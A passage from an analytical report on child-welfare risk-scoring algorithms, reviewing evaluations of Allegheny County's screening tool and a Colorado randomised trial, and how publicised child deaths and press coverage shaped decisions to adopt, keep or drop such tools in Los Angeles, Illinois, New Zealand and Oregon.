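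The ambassador in India presumably knew about both storms without watching American television. If so, the coverage mattered for some reason other than informing the government of the storms. Eisensee and Strömberg could not determine whether politicians wanted good publicity, responded to public pressure or took airtime as a sign that Americans cared. An agency that already has its system's error rates is in a similar position when a newspaper reports a failure it knew about. Very little coverage may be enough to affect a government's response, since 85% of the disasters that made the news appeared on only one day.

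Still, relief was an unusually easy decision. A single ambassador could declare a disaster, which until 2002 allowed the head of the mission to spend up to $25,000. Announcing a review of an algorithm or pausing a pilot is about as easy, but removing a score that call screeners use on every shift is harder. If news coverage affects decisions about algorithms the way it affected relief, it should affect reviews and pauses more than cancellations.

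Eisensee and Strömberg suspect that the media influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people have more direct information about what happens at home. Government algorithms are a domestic matter, but few citizens have direct information about how often one fails. News coverage may therefore influence policy on a fraud-detection score more than policy on local roads, whose condition people can see for themselves.

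Coverage also favours some kinds of harm over others. Ten times as many deaths made a disaster about 10 percentage points more likely to appear on the news, but ten times as many people affected added only 3 points. Relief responded about equally to deaths and to the number of people affected. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to get the same expected coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found that coverage is also skewed outside American television. They examined how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered disasters abroad, using 135 million articles published since 2016, and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. These findings suggest that an algorithm linked to a single child's death would get more coverage than one that slightly underpays 50,000 pensioners.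 If governments respond to coverage, they will be slower to fix the underpayments.

Researchers could use the same design to compare algorithm failures that came to light in busy news weeks with similar failures from quiet ones, but they would have fewer cases. With 500 incidents instead of 5,212 disasters, and everything else equal, the standard error on the 3-point fall in relief would grow from about 1 point to about 3.5, too large to distinguish the effect from zero. News coverage might affect hearings, audits and temporary suspensions more than cancellations, so those three outcomes would be a better place to start.

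## Evaluations of child-welfare screening tools

Officials can judge whether a publicised failure was typical only if someone has measured the system's overall record. Several researchers have done this for child-welfare risk scores. One pair ran a randomised trial, which is seldom possible once an agency relies on a tool.

### How the AFST works

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County handles reports of suspected maltreatment. State staff first sort the reports by type. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, whatever the screening tool's score. The remaining reports mostly allege neglect, and the county may close them without an investigation. These neglect reports made up 85% of the reports in the study.

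For a neglect report, a call screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in a county database that links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services. Screeners could see these records before the AFST existed, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not tell whether anyone had looked. The screener then runs the tool, which uses a statistical model to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home by court order within two years if the county investigates. The model uses records on everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators, but does not use race. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

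If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close the report. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a notice recommends closing the report, but staff can investigate anyway without approval. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default. The county has changed these cutoffs several times. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score, so it cannot directly influence any later decision to seek a child's removal.

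Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in Colorado. The chance that a child would be removed from home within two years was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Slightly more than half of the children with the top score were not removed in that period, so a high score does not establish that a child is in danger.

Allegheny's screeners do not normally learn what happened to a child after they made their recommendation. In the very rare cases where a report is followed by a death or near-death, staff may hear what went wrong. Without aggregate performance data, almost the only outcomes screeners hear about are ones that could become salient incidents.

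### The Stanford evaluations

Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. The earlier one, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children named in neglect reports before the county adopted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool with about 34,000 named in reports between December 2016 and May 2018. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or received another report about the child within 60 days. It counted a decision to close a report as accurate if no new report came in that time.

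After the tool was introduced, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children than for white children. Decisions to close reports may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children investigated stopped falling. Among the 11 screeners who handled many reports both before and after the introduction, decisions did not become significantly more consistent.

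Other changes made at the same time can distort a before-and-after comparison. When Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), it also narrowed a rule requiring home visits, from families with children under seven to families with children under four. Most of the small loss of accuracy in closed reports was among children aged four to six, whom the rule no longer covered, so the AFST score may not have caused the loss.

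The later evaluation compared the same earlier period with the 17 months from October 2019, which included the first year of the pandemic. According to Allegheny County's summary, the chance that a neglect report led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points. Children with low scores became less likely to be investigated, and those with high scores substantially more likely. Investigated families were 20% less likely to end up with an open case, but the likelihood also fell by 18% for abuse reports, which the score could not affect, so other policies probably caused both declines.

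Removals from home after an investigation also fell. The summary attributes some of this to the tool and the policies around it, because the fall was statistically significant for neglect reports but smaller and not significant for abuse reports. That reasoning is weak because there were far fewer abuse reports, which makes the same effect harder to detect among them, and because the relevant test is whether the two changes differ from each other.

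### Did the score narrow racial gaps?

Rittenhouse and colleagues made that more direct comparison. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the AFST under contract, still work with the county, and disclose interests in a company that does data analytics consulting. Their study covers 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Its basic measure is

(change in the rate for Black children) − (change in the rate for white children)

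where the rate is the share of reports that staff screen in. Before the AFST, that rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children, and the gap then shrank by 3.3 points. Some of the original gap reflected differences between the families. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore calculated scores for older reports as well, and compared reports with the same score and similar allegations. This smaller gap of 6.4 points shrank by 3.1.

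The method assumes that the gap would not have changed without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent earlier trend. The gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, where the default applies, falling by 6 points, or 65%. A separate campaign against bias would probably have affected lower-scoring reports just as much. But in the yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and later widened again, while the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

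The evidence on removals is less certain. Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, since a countywide change in removals would probably affect those cases too. By this measure, the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval ranges from almost closing the gap to no change. The county's 2023 summary cited an earlier version of the same research as showing a 73% reduction, marked as significant.

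A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that fewer Black families face investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added white children at high risk of removal to the pool of investigations. They also used later removals and confirmed allegations to count staff errors. The table gives their results per 1,000 neglect reports.

| Outcome | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
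|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was removed within six months (false negative) | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no child was removed within six months (false positive) | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, but no allegation was confirmed (alternative false positive) | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

All the rates fell, whereas both measures of false positives rose for abuse reports, so a general trend is a poor explanation for the drop in false positives. The same check isn't possible for false negatives, because the county investigates every abuse report.

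The study's sample averages about 8,000 neglect reports a year, roughly half involving Black children. At that volume, the false negatives in the table come to about 180 a year before the tool and 155 after it. If the tool caused the whole improvement, it prevented around 25 errors a year, but nobody can identify which cases those were, while a reporter could find the 155 errors that remained.

### The Colorado trial

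Grimon and Mills offer the strongest evidence that a score can protect children, because their trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to staff or hidden. It ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. Staff could use the scores they saw as they liked, and even the highest scores carried no default decision.

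Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six types of admission associated with maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and avoidable emergency visits, into one index of harm. The index averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available to staff. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower (p = 0.068), though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from very small to 40%.

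Earlier versions of the study reported a 29% fall in injuries, based on 3,431 children. The 21% figure uses all 4,681. Grimon and Mills now base their main results on the full sample because they had not registered the smaller one in advance. They still find larger effects among children who entered in the first year of the trial, whom they could follow for longer. The full sample probably understates the effect somewhat, because children who entered late had little time to be injured and staff could see everyone's score once the trial ended.

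In the most striking result, access to the score reduced a child's chance of being in the 1% with the highest harm index by about 60%. Judging from the published figures, this group included roughly 31 of about 2,100 children without an available score and 16 of about 2,600 with one. Grimon and Mills had not planned this analysis in advance either. They had registered the six types of admission beforehand, but not the way they combined them. The result is also based on fewer than 50 children, so it could change a good deal in another trial.

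In the trial, about 30% of reports led to an investigation with or without the score. There was also no detectable change in removals from home, new reports about the same children, or total hospital visits.

Evidence on race is limited because only 170 of the children were recorded as Black. Staff without the score investigated Black children 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was 13 points smaller when staff had the score, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported highly significant reductions in the gaps in harm between groups of children. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the corrected reductions are not distinguishable from zero. The county's 2023 summary presents the trial's reduction in hospitalisation gaps as statistically significant.

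Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, rather than Grimon and Mills, developed the tool. The centre also supplied the scores and the random assignments. A coding error at the centre overwrote the status of some children, and Grimon and Mills excluded 238 of them. The effect on the harm index is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10) under an extreme assumption about how such children would have fared. The hospital records are more independent because they came from the state hospital association and the developers had not used them to build the model.

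### Why critics report different figures

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew nearly the opposite lesson about race from Allegheny's data. They compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the score had decided alone, and found that the score alone would have produced a larger racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. Both findings can be right, because a score that is more unequal than the staff who use it can still help them decide more equally than before, for example by correcting them in cases where their own judgment was most uneven.

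The Colorado trial allows comparisons between staff using the score, staff working without it, and the score alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate the results for the score alone, assuming that the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk would be investigated. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when staff used the score than under this score-only rule, though some of the estimates are imprecise. The rule would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without the score.

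Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison by Cheng and colleagues purely theoretical, because the county never meant the AFST to work without human supervision. That is a good response to the claim that adopting the tool made decisions more unequal. But the comparison still matters to an agency considering giving staff less discretion, which a default to investigate does to some extent.

In 2022 the Associated Press publicised a racial gap in "mandatory" flags. Data on flags alone cannot show how often staff would have investigated the same children without them. The gap also does not prove that the model treats similar families differently. If removal is more common in one group, an accurate predictor of removal will flag that group more often, though whether removals are a fair guide to danger is disputed.

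### Predicting harm or predicting the agency

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicts a decision by caseworkers and a court, because nobody has complete records of which children suffered harm. Critics object that such a model learns the agency's past practices as well as the risks to children.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 children, and 100 in each are in serious danger. The agency watches one neighbourhood more closely and removes 60 of its endangered children from their homes, but only 30 in the other. A model trained on removals will put the average risk at 6% in the first neighbourhood and 3% in the second, although the danger is the same. If researchers test the model against later removals, its predictions will look accurate as long as the agency keeps watching the first neighbourhood more closely.

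Some evidence suggests that real agencies behave this way. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan by Baron and colleagues, who found that reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Unequal treatment and real differences in risk can both contribute to the racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite research that attributes much of the national gap to differences in risk, partly because confirmed abuse follows the same racial pattern as infant mortality and low birth weight.

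The objection applies to the evaluations as well as the model. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a closed report as a mistake only if the child was later removed from home, so a child who was badly neglected but never removed is not counted as a false negative. They acknowledge that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the AFST probably did not change how often this happens. If so, the measured fall in errors could be real even though the measured level is wrong.

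Hospital records provide a partial check. In the Colorado trial, children with higher scores later had more admissions associated with maltreatment, even among families whose scores staff never saw, so the model predicted something beyond the agency's own behaviour. This does not show that a given score indicates the same level of danger for every group, and it concerns Colorado's model, not Allegheny's. Doctors may also be biased. Several studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black. This bias should affect injury counts less than diagnoses of maltreatment.

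#### Choices that look technical

A 2023 audit of the AFST by the American Civil Liberties Union examined the design choices behind the score. Some of these choices, such as showing screeners only the highest score in a household, affect which families the tool flags even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring above 17. A family with one child would then have a 15% chance of exceeding that threshold, and a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) if siblings' scores were unrelated. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real difference is smaller, but large families are still more likely to exceed the threshold. In Allegheny, reports involving Black children tend to list more children.

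The choice of records matters too, because a parent who gets help from county services leaves records in the county's database that a parent who pays for private care does not. The cutoff for the default also depends partly on how many families the county is willing to investigate. An evaluation can estimate the effects of each choice, but it usually tests only the version that the agency adopted.

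### How staff use the scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that Allegheny's screeners made decisions that matched the score more closely after the county introduced the tool. They also found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when a glitch showed them the wrong score. Screeners could see the allegation and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the glitch affected only a small fraction of reports, and the wrong scores were generally close to the right ones.

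This evidence is directly relevant to how much a single wrong score should count. The same glitch affected multiple scores. Human judgment limited the damage but did not get the fault fixed quickly.

Staff in Colorado wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, yet they did not investigate children with high scores any more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Meeting notes partly support this explanation. When a score was available, staff more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that separated new events from old ones. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

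Staff also seem to have made better choices about which children to screen in when they had the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children screened in with the score, compared with 6% of those screened in without it. Among children whose reports staff closed, later harm was slightly lower when the score had been available, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

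In Allegheny, by contrast, much of the effect came from the default at the top of the scale. Grimon and Mills estimate that a similar rule would have added little in Colorado. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports staff closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool, so staff using the tool were already finding most of the children a default would have caught. The two counties' results therefore support different designs. An agency that copied Allegheny's model without the default could not assume it would get Allegheny's results, and it might not get Colorado's either if its screeners worked alone instead of in teams.

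### Families investigated without cause

On these figures, staff in both counties probably made better decisions with a score than without one, and there is no good evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in investigations. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Neither the reduction in injuries nor the reduction in the removal gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a score might work differently elsewhere.

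The evaluations also measure missed children better than they measure needless investigations. In Allegheny, an investigator visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and can take up to 60 days. At about 8,000 neglect reports a year, the rates in the table imply roughly 1,500 investigations a year that confirm no allegation, which is almost ten times the number of false negatives but down from about 1,850 before the AFST. Some of these families may have received useful help, and some allegations may have been true but impossible to confirm, but the other families were investigated needlessly.

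Despite the overall improvement, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common after the AFST was introduced among families with the highest scores, as one would expect when the default is to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues doubt that this harm outweighs the benefits, because high-risk families may gain from services at home and because leaving a child in danger is so harmful. They also say that the harms and benefits of an investigation are unknown, so their conclusion depends partly on how one weighs unnecessary investigations against children left in danger, and a wrongly suspected parent might weigh these differently.

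In their financial estimate for Colorado, Grimon and Mills assumed that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment, at a public saving of at least $62,500 each, or $1.25 million in total. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The estimate leaves out the burden on investigated families. This omission matters little in Colorado, where the number of investigations did not change, but it would matter in a county where scores led to more investigations. All of these evaluations used administrative or hospital records, which do not include families' own accounts of being investigated.

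## Decisions to adopt, keep or drop child-welfare screening tools

A publicised failure can lead a child-welfare agency to adopt a screening tool as well as to drop one. When a child dies after caseworkers have closed a report, the failure is a human one, and officials may respond by buying an algorithm.

### Child deaths and the first Los Angeles test

Caregivers killed eight-year-old Gabriel Fernandez in May 2013, after Los Angeles County had investigated his home in Palmdale six times. That year the county's Department of Children and Family Services hired the software company SAS to test a risk score called AURA. The Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site, described the test in 2016. SAS retrospectively scored reports from 2013 and checked what happened to the children over the next six months. AURA would have flagged about 4,000 reports, or 11 a day. In 171 of them, a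 child was later killed or nearly killed.

A department spokesman emphasised that the other 3,829 flags, about 96% of the total, were false positives. The Chronicle of Social Change's opinion column *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM* described the test as a spectacular success because the 171 cases were 76% of all the deaths and severe injuries. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they imply about 225 deaths and severe injuries among roughly 40,000 reports. About 1 in 23 flagged reports preceded a death or severe injury, compared with about 1 in 670 of the others.

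The county dropped AURA without using it on live cases. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, told the county's elected supervisors that the number of false positives could overwhelm the system and that SAS's method was a "black box". The county thus rejected AURA because of aggregate performance data and secrecy, without any publicised failure of the tool.

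The supervisors returned to the subject after another child, eleven-year-old Yonatan Aguilar, died on August 22, 2016, allegedly from abuse or neglect by his mother. Four weeks later they ordered a review of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of questionnaires that caseworkers across California use to assess safety and risk. They also asked about alternatives, including AURA. In their motion, they suggested that SDM might have inherent shortcomings, but Yonatan's family had scored as high risk on its risk questionnaire in four investigations.

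The death led the supervisors to consider algorithms within a month, and the review took eight months. Nash, a retired judge who directed the county's Office of Child Protection, concluded in May 2017 that the questionnaire had been right about this family. Nash recommended retraining staff to use SDM properly and waiting to see how predictive analytics developed before adopting an algorithm.

The review also reports that, among children who died after an SDM assessment, 142 had a high or very high risk rating and 112 had a low or moderate one. Because those counts include only bad outcomes, they cannot show how well the ratings distinguish between families. A statewide study that Nash cites provides that evidence. Within 18 months, investigators confirmed new maltreatment in 22.9% of families rated very high risk and 5.2% of those rated low.

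### How agencies react when people miss a child

A publicised death can also change decisions people make without an algorithm. In November 2008, the British press reported that 17-month-old Peter Connelly had died in London despite repeated contact with social workers and doctors. Councils across England then asked the courts to take many more children into care. American critics call such a surge a "foster-care panic". Publicity may not explain all of the English rise, because it coincided with a recession that may have put more families under strain.

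A single child's death can affect thousands of decisions about other families even when no software is involved, so some of the reaction to a failed algorithm may be a reaction to the death itself. However, an agency can stop using a risk score and go back to the earlier procedure. It cannot stop using caseworkers, so it retrains them, supervises them more closely or tells them to be more cautious. A higher cancellation rate for algorithms than for human procedures would therefore not prove that officials judge algorithms more harshly.

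### The Los Angeles pilot and its expansion

More children later died in the Antelope Valley, the part of the county where Gabriel Fernandez had lived. The Los Angeles Times' *‘The worst thing that happens in the system is a child dying’* (2021) reports that these deaths, including those of Anthony Avalos and of Noah Cuatro, a four-year-old who died in 2019, led to calls for more resources there. In August 2021 the county began using a new risk score in three offices, including one in the Antelope Valley.

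Ho and Burke of the Associated Press link the Los Angeles tool to this series of deaths. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022) also mentions high caseloads, decades-old technology, inconsistent staffing and a 2019 state audit as background. The deaths were probably one reason for the pilot, but it launched two years after Noah's death, and the county had been looking at predictive tools since 2013.

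Los Angeles County staff score reports only after screening them in for investigation (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). If the score is in the top 10% and the family has a child aged 10 or younger, the investigation gets extra supervision. In tests on past records, 56.9% of children in the top 10% entered foster care within 24 months, compared with 8% of the others. Because no family is investigated on the basis of this score, one of the main objections to Allegheny's tool does not apply.

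The developers, who also built Allegheny's tool, report that deaths and near-deaths after these high-risk investigations were 23% less common in pilot offices than in other offices, a statistically significant difference. The offices may have differed in ways other than the use of a score, so this is weaker evidence than Colorado's randomised trial. Los Angeles County DCFS said in *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) that the tool continued to show promise. Three more offices joined in June 2025, twelve between February and April 2026, and the last in June 2026.

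Publicised deaths may have helped to start the pilot, but its expansion followed favourable performance data. This sequence is consistent with a decision based on evidence, but also with a county that had already decided to expand and wanted supporting figures. The second explanation is less likely because four years passed between launch and expansion, and a county determined to expand could have done so earlier.

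Fear of a future incident still influenced how the county used the score. In July 2025, three offices began using low scores to identify investigations they might safely close early. The developers and county leaders required the criteria to be "defensible to the public" and associated with very low rates of death and near-death. They excluded families with a current allegation of physical abuse or a previous confirmed allegation, among others. Over five months, 1,167 of the offices' 2,005 investigations had scores in the lower half, but only 378 met all the criteria. Staff reviewed each of those 378 before deciding whether to close it. Some of the exclusions protect children whose danger the score underestimates, but others may mainly spare officials from having to explain a death after a low score.

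### Illinois, 2017

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the Florida nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its partner Mindshare Technology. The program compared current cases with those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, so past deaths shaped its design. There is less evidence that publicised deaths led Illinois to adopt it. The department's director at the time, George Sheldon, had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida, according to Chicago Tribune reporting quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017).

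The program gave each child named in an abuse report a score from 1 to 100. The department publicly described the scores as risks of death or severe injury within two years. The Tribune obtained the scores through a public records request and found that more than 4,100 children had scored 90 or above, including 369 who had scored 100. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

The scores could not have been literal probabilities. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or severe injury within two years, Illinois should have expected at least 3,690 such cases. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed only how closely a child matched past cases, and that the wording on the department's website had been confusing. It also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. That small share rebuts the complaint that the program flagged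 almost everyone, but it does not show whether the flagged children were in greater danger than others.

Illinois's child abuse prediction program missed children who died. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, was found dead under a couch in April 2017, after at least ten abuse investigations. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’* names a second child, Itachi Boyle. In December 2017, the child-welfare department's new director, Beverly Walker, ended the program, telling the Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

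Two missed deaths are limited evidence of such a program's accuracy. A tool that flagged half of all children who later died would miss both of two randomly chosen deaths a quarter of the time, and reporters do not choose deaths at random. A more informative test would have been to count how many of the 4,100 high-scoring children later came to serious harm, and how many of the others did. Neither Walker nor Eckerd gave those figures in their published comments.

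The Tribune found a better reason for concern in the two children's files. Both contained data entry errors, and the program had not linked many children's cases to investigations of their siblings or of other adults in the home. The missing links probably affected other children's scores too, since they could lower the score of any child whose danger was recorded in a relative's file. Eckerd blamed the department's data. Walker planned to improve how the department linked investigations, which suggests that officials could have repaired the data and tested the program again before deciding whether to keep it.

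The contract had other problems too. Another Tribune passage, which a reader quoted below Miller's post, describes it as one of several no-bid contracts that Sheldon gave to associates from Florida. Sheldon left in June 2017. In July, two inspectors general found that Sheldon and the department had mismanaged the deal by classifying it as a grant, which avoided the state's bidding rules. Walker inherited a $366,000 program with a mismanaged contract, overwhelmed staff and faulty data.

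The deaths may have triggered Illinois's cancellation of the program, but it might well have ended without them. Los Angeles had already rejected AURA over a similar number of false positives, before AURA could miss any child in a live case. The deaths the program missed gave Walker a simple public reason to cancel it, and there is no record of a comparable study of its results that could have supported keeping it. Eckerd listed seven other states using versions of the program at the time, so Illinois's experience did not immediately end its use elsewhere.

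### New Zealand, 2015

New Zealand's government stopped a study of a predictive tool before the tool could fail in use. Researchers at the University of Auckland had built a model to identify children at risk of maltreatment, using data on families who received welfare benefits. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) report in *Governing by Algorithm?* that the researchers tested the model on the records of 57,986 children, and that its accuracy score was 76%. This means that the model would rank a randomly chosen child who suffered maltreatment as higher risk than a randomly chosen child who did not 76% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

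In November 2014, officials at the Ministry of Social Development proposed an "observational study" that would score all of the roughly 60,000 children born in 2015, then check two years later whether the high-risk children had been harmed. Anne Tolley, who had been the responsible minister for two months, wrote on the briefing: "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She ordered the work to stop and arranged for the briefing to be released with her comments. Heavy press coverage followed in July 2015.

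Tolley thought that officials meant to withhold help from children to test the predictions. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that all children would have received the normal services, and that agencies would have acted on any report of abuse. By this account, the study was stopped because Tolley misunderstood it.

But Tolley's objection did not depend entirely on that misunderstanding. According to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the briefing itself warned that information about a very high-risk child could sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the model's development, was also concerned about waiting and watching. She predicted that some of the high-risk children would suffer tragic outcomes and that officials would then have to admit "yes we knew they were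 high risk at birth". Even if the model worked well, the study would have created a written record of warnings that nobody followed, which would likely have led to highly visible incidents.

Tolley gave the original order before the documents became public, so the press coverage cannot have caused it, but the coverage may explain why the project did not recover. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin conclude that the political reaction ended the algorithm's prospects in New Zealand, and that organisational issues mattered more than its predictive ability. In interviews in 2021, Tolley said she had also worried about bureaucratic overreach, preferred solutions from within communities, and doubted that the public had accepted the idea. Recollections from six years later are weak evidence of motive, but these are consistent with her earlier decision to reverse a school closure after consulting local people.

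The government continued work on the predictive model at first. Tolley told RNZ that staff were testing it on historical data, and the ministry planned tests in a simulated setting. Stopping one risky experiment could have been a cautious step towards using the tool, but the government eventually used teams of staff from several agencies instead.

### Oregon, 2022

Oregon stopped using its risk score, in use since 2018, after press coverage of statistics about another agency's tool rather than of a single family's case. As discussed earlier, the coverage may or may not have hastened the decision. A 2019 Oregon DHS paper gives some idea of the case for the tool that officials had to weigh against the coverage. It reported that screeners sent 51% of 85,974 reports for investigation in 2018, up from 43% of 67,466 in 2012. Within two years, 13% of investigated reports had led to a child's removal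 from home, but so had 8% of the reports that screeners had closed. The small gap suggested that screeners could better choose which reports to investigate.

Oregon had also changed the design by using separate cutoffs for racial and ethnic groups, to balance the rates at which the tool wrongly labelled children as high or low risk. The disparities reported in Allegheny were therefore a poor guide to Oregon's, and to whether Oregon's correction worked.

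The department's May 19 email to staff cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities, and a spokesman declined to elaborate. The department did not publish current error rates for its own tool, though it could have. Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned the department about racial bias after the Associated Press investigation, welcomed the decision as a response to his concerns. Political pressure is therefore a plausible influence, but a senator's account of his own influence is weak evidence for it.

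Ho and Burke report two other circumstances that would have made the tool easier to drop. The agency was preparing to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years, and it had already paused a second algorithm and considered three more without building any. In *Not magic* (2023), Ho and Burke wrote that Oregon had dropped the tool entirely because of equity concerns. Their 2022 report had given more weight to the new screening process, and the later article offers no new evidence for the firmer explanation.

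The replacement came from the SDM family of tools, which Los Angeles had reviewed after Yonatan Aguilar's death. That publicised death led Los Angeles officials to question SDM and consider predictive analytics, the approach that the other agency replaced with SDM after bad publicity.

### Allegheny County's decision to keep its tool

Reports on Allegheny County's screening tool focused on racial disparities in 2022 and on one named family in 2023. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, took their baby daughter to hospital after she began refusing her bottles. The girl was dehydrated and malnourished. Child-welfare officials placed her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. Ho and Burke reported that the Hackneys' lawyer had filed a federal civil rights complaint, and that the US Justice Department was examining whether the county's tool discriminated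 against people with disabilities.

The Hackneys could not find out what part the score had played because the county would not disclose it. They believed that hospital staff had reported them and that the county had then run the tool, which is standard for neglect reports. A high score might have led to the investigation, but a screener might well have sent an investigator to see a malnourished baby without any score. The investigator and the court that later considered the case would not normally have seen the score. Even if the tool treated disability unfairly in general, it might have made no difference in this case.

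The tool had used federal disability benefits as one predictor, and researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that a record of using county mental-health and related services could raise a score by as much as three points on the 20-point scale. County officials answered that such data can help predict outcomes, and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Even if the data improve prediction, that does not settle whether a parent should come under greater suspicion for having used a public service.

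The federal scrutiny was reported but not officially confirmed. Justice Department and county spokespeople declined to discuss it, and the journalists relied partly on anonymous sources. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) still describes it that way. Allegheny County kept using the tool and continues to present it as part of its work. County officials told the Associated Press that they had updated the tool over time and removed welfare benefits and birth records from the data it used.

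#### Did evaluations protect it?

Published evaluations may explain why the county kept the tool. It commissioned independent evaluators in 2015 and published their reports on the tool's implementation and effects in 2018 and 2019, so it already had figures when critics published theirs. It answered the 2022 criticism by calling the researchers' comparison hypothetical and pointing out that staff could override the score. Officials also cited evidence that the tool had reduced racial gaps in screening decisions.

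The other cases partly support this explanation. Los Angeles expanded its tool after a favourable evaluation. Illinois had no comparable published results when it cancelled its tool, and Oregon's 2019 paper described the tool's design and its tests on past data, but not its effects on live decisions. However, an agency committed to a tool is also more likely to pay for an evaluation, so commitment could explain both the evaluations and the tool's survival. Allegheny's early results were mixed, and some gains in accuracy faded. The results may have helped the tool survive mainly by showing that the county was willing to check it.

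#### Did consultation or political support protect it?

Allegheny County consulted the community before launch and commissioned an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who judged the tool ethically appropriate. These steps seem less convincing as an explanation for why the county kept its tool once New Zealand is included. The ministry there presented its work to expert groups and a Māori reference group and commissioned several ethical reviews, including one by Dare, but Tolley still stopped the study. Oregon had also held workshops with staff, supervisors and lawyers while building its tool.

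The consultation in New Zealand may have left out the people whose support mattered most. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive, later said that officials should have built up the minister's understanding gradually before seeking her support. The first official advice Tolley received as minister was a request to note progress on a study she had had no part in planning.

Illinois and Oregon also had recent or frequent changes of leadership. In Illinois, as in New Zealand, the person who stopped the work had not chosen it, and so could blame a predecessor or officials for any problem. New leaders do not always drop a tool, however. Los Angeles had a different director, Brandon Nichols, by 2023 and went on to expand its tool. Nichols supported it while admitting that his agency lacked the expertise to understand how it worked.

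There is little direct evidence of political backing for the tool in Allegheny. A local foundation supported the project from 2014, other jurisdictions sought the county's advice, and in 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services funded a study by the tool's developers that recommended the county's approach as a possible model. Allegheny therefore had an investment and a reputation to protect, but this does not establish that local politicians defended the tool in private or would have faced consequences for dropping it.

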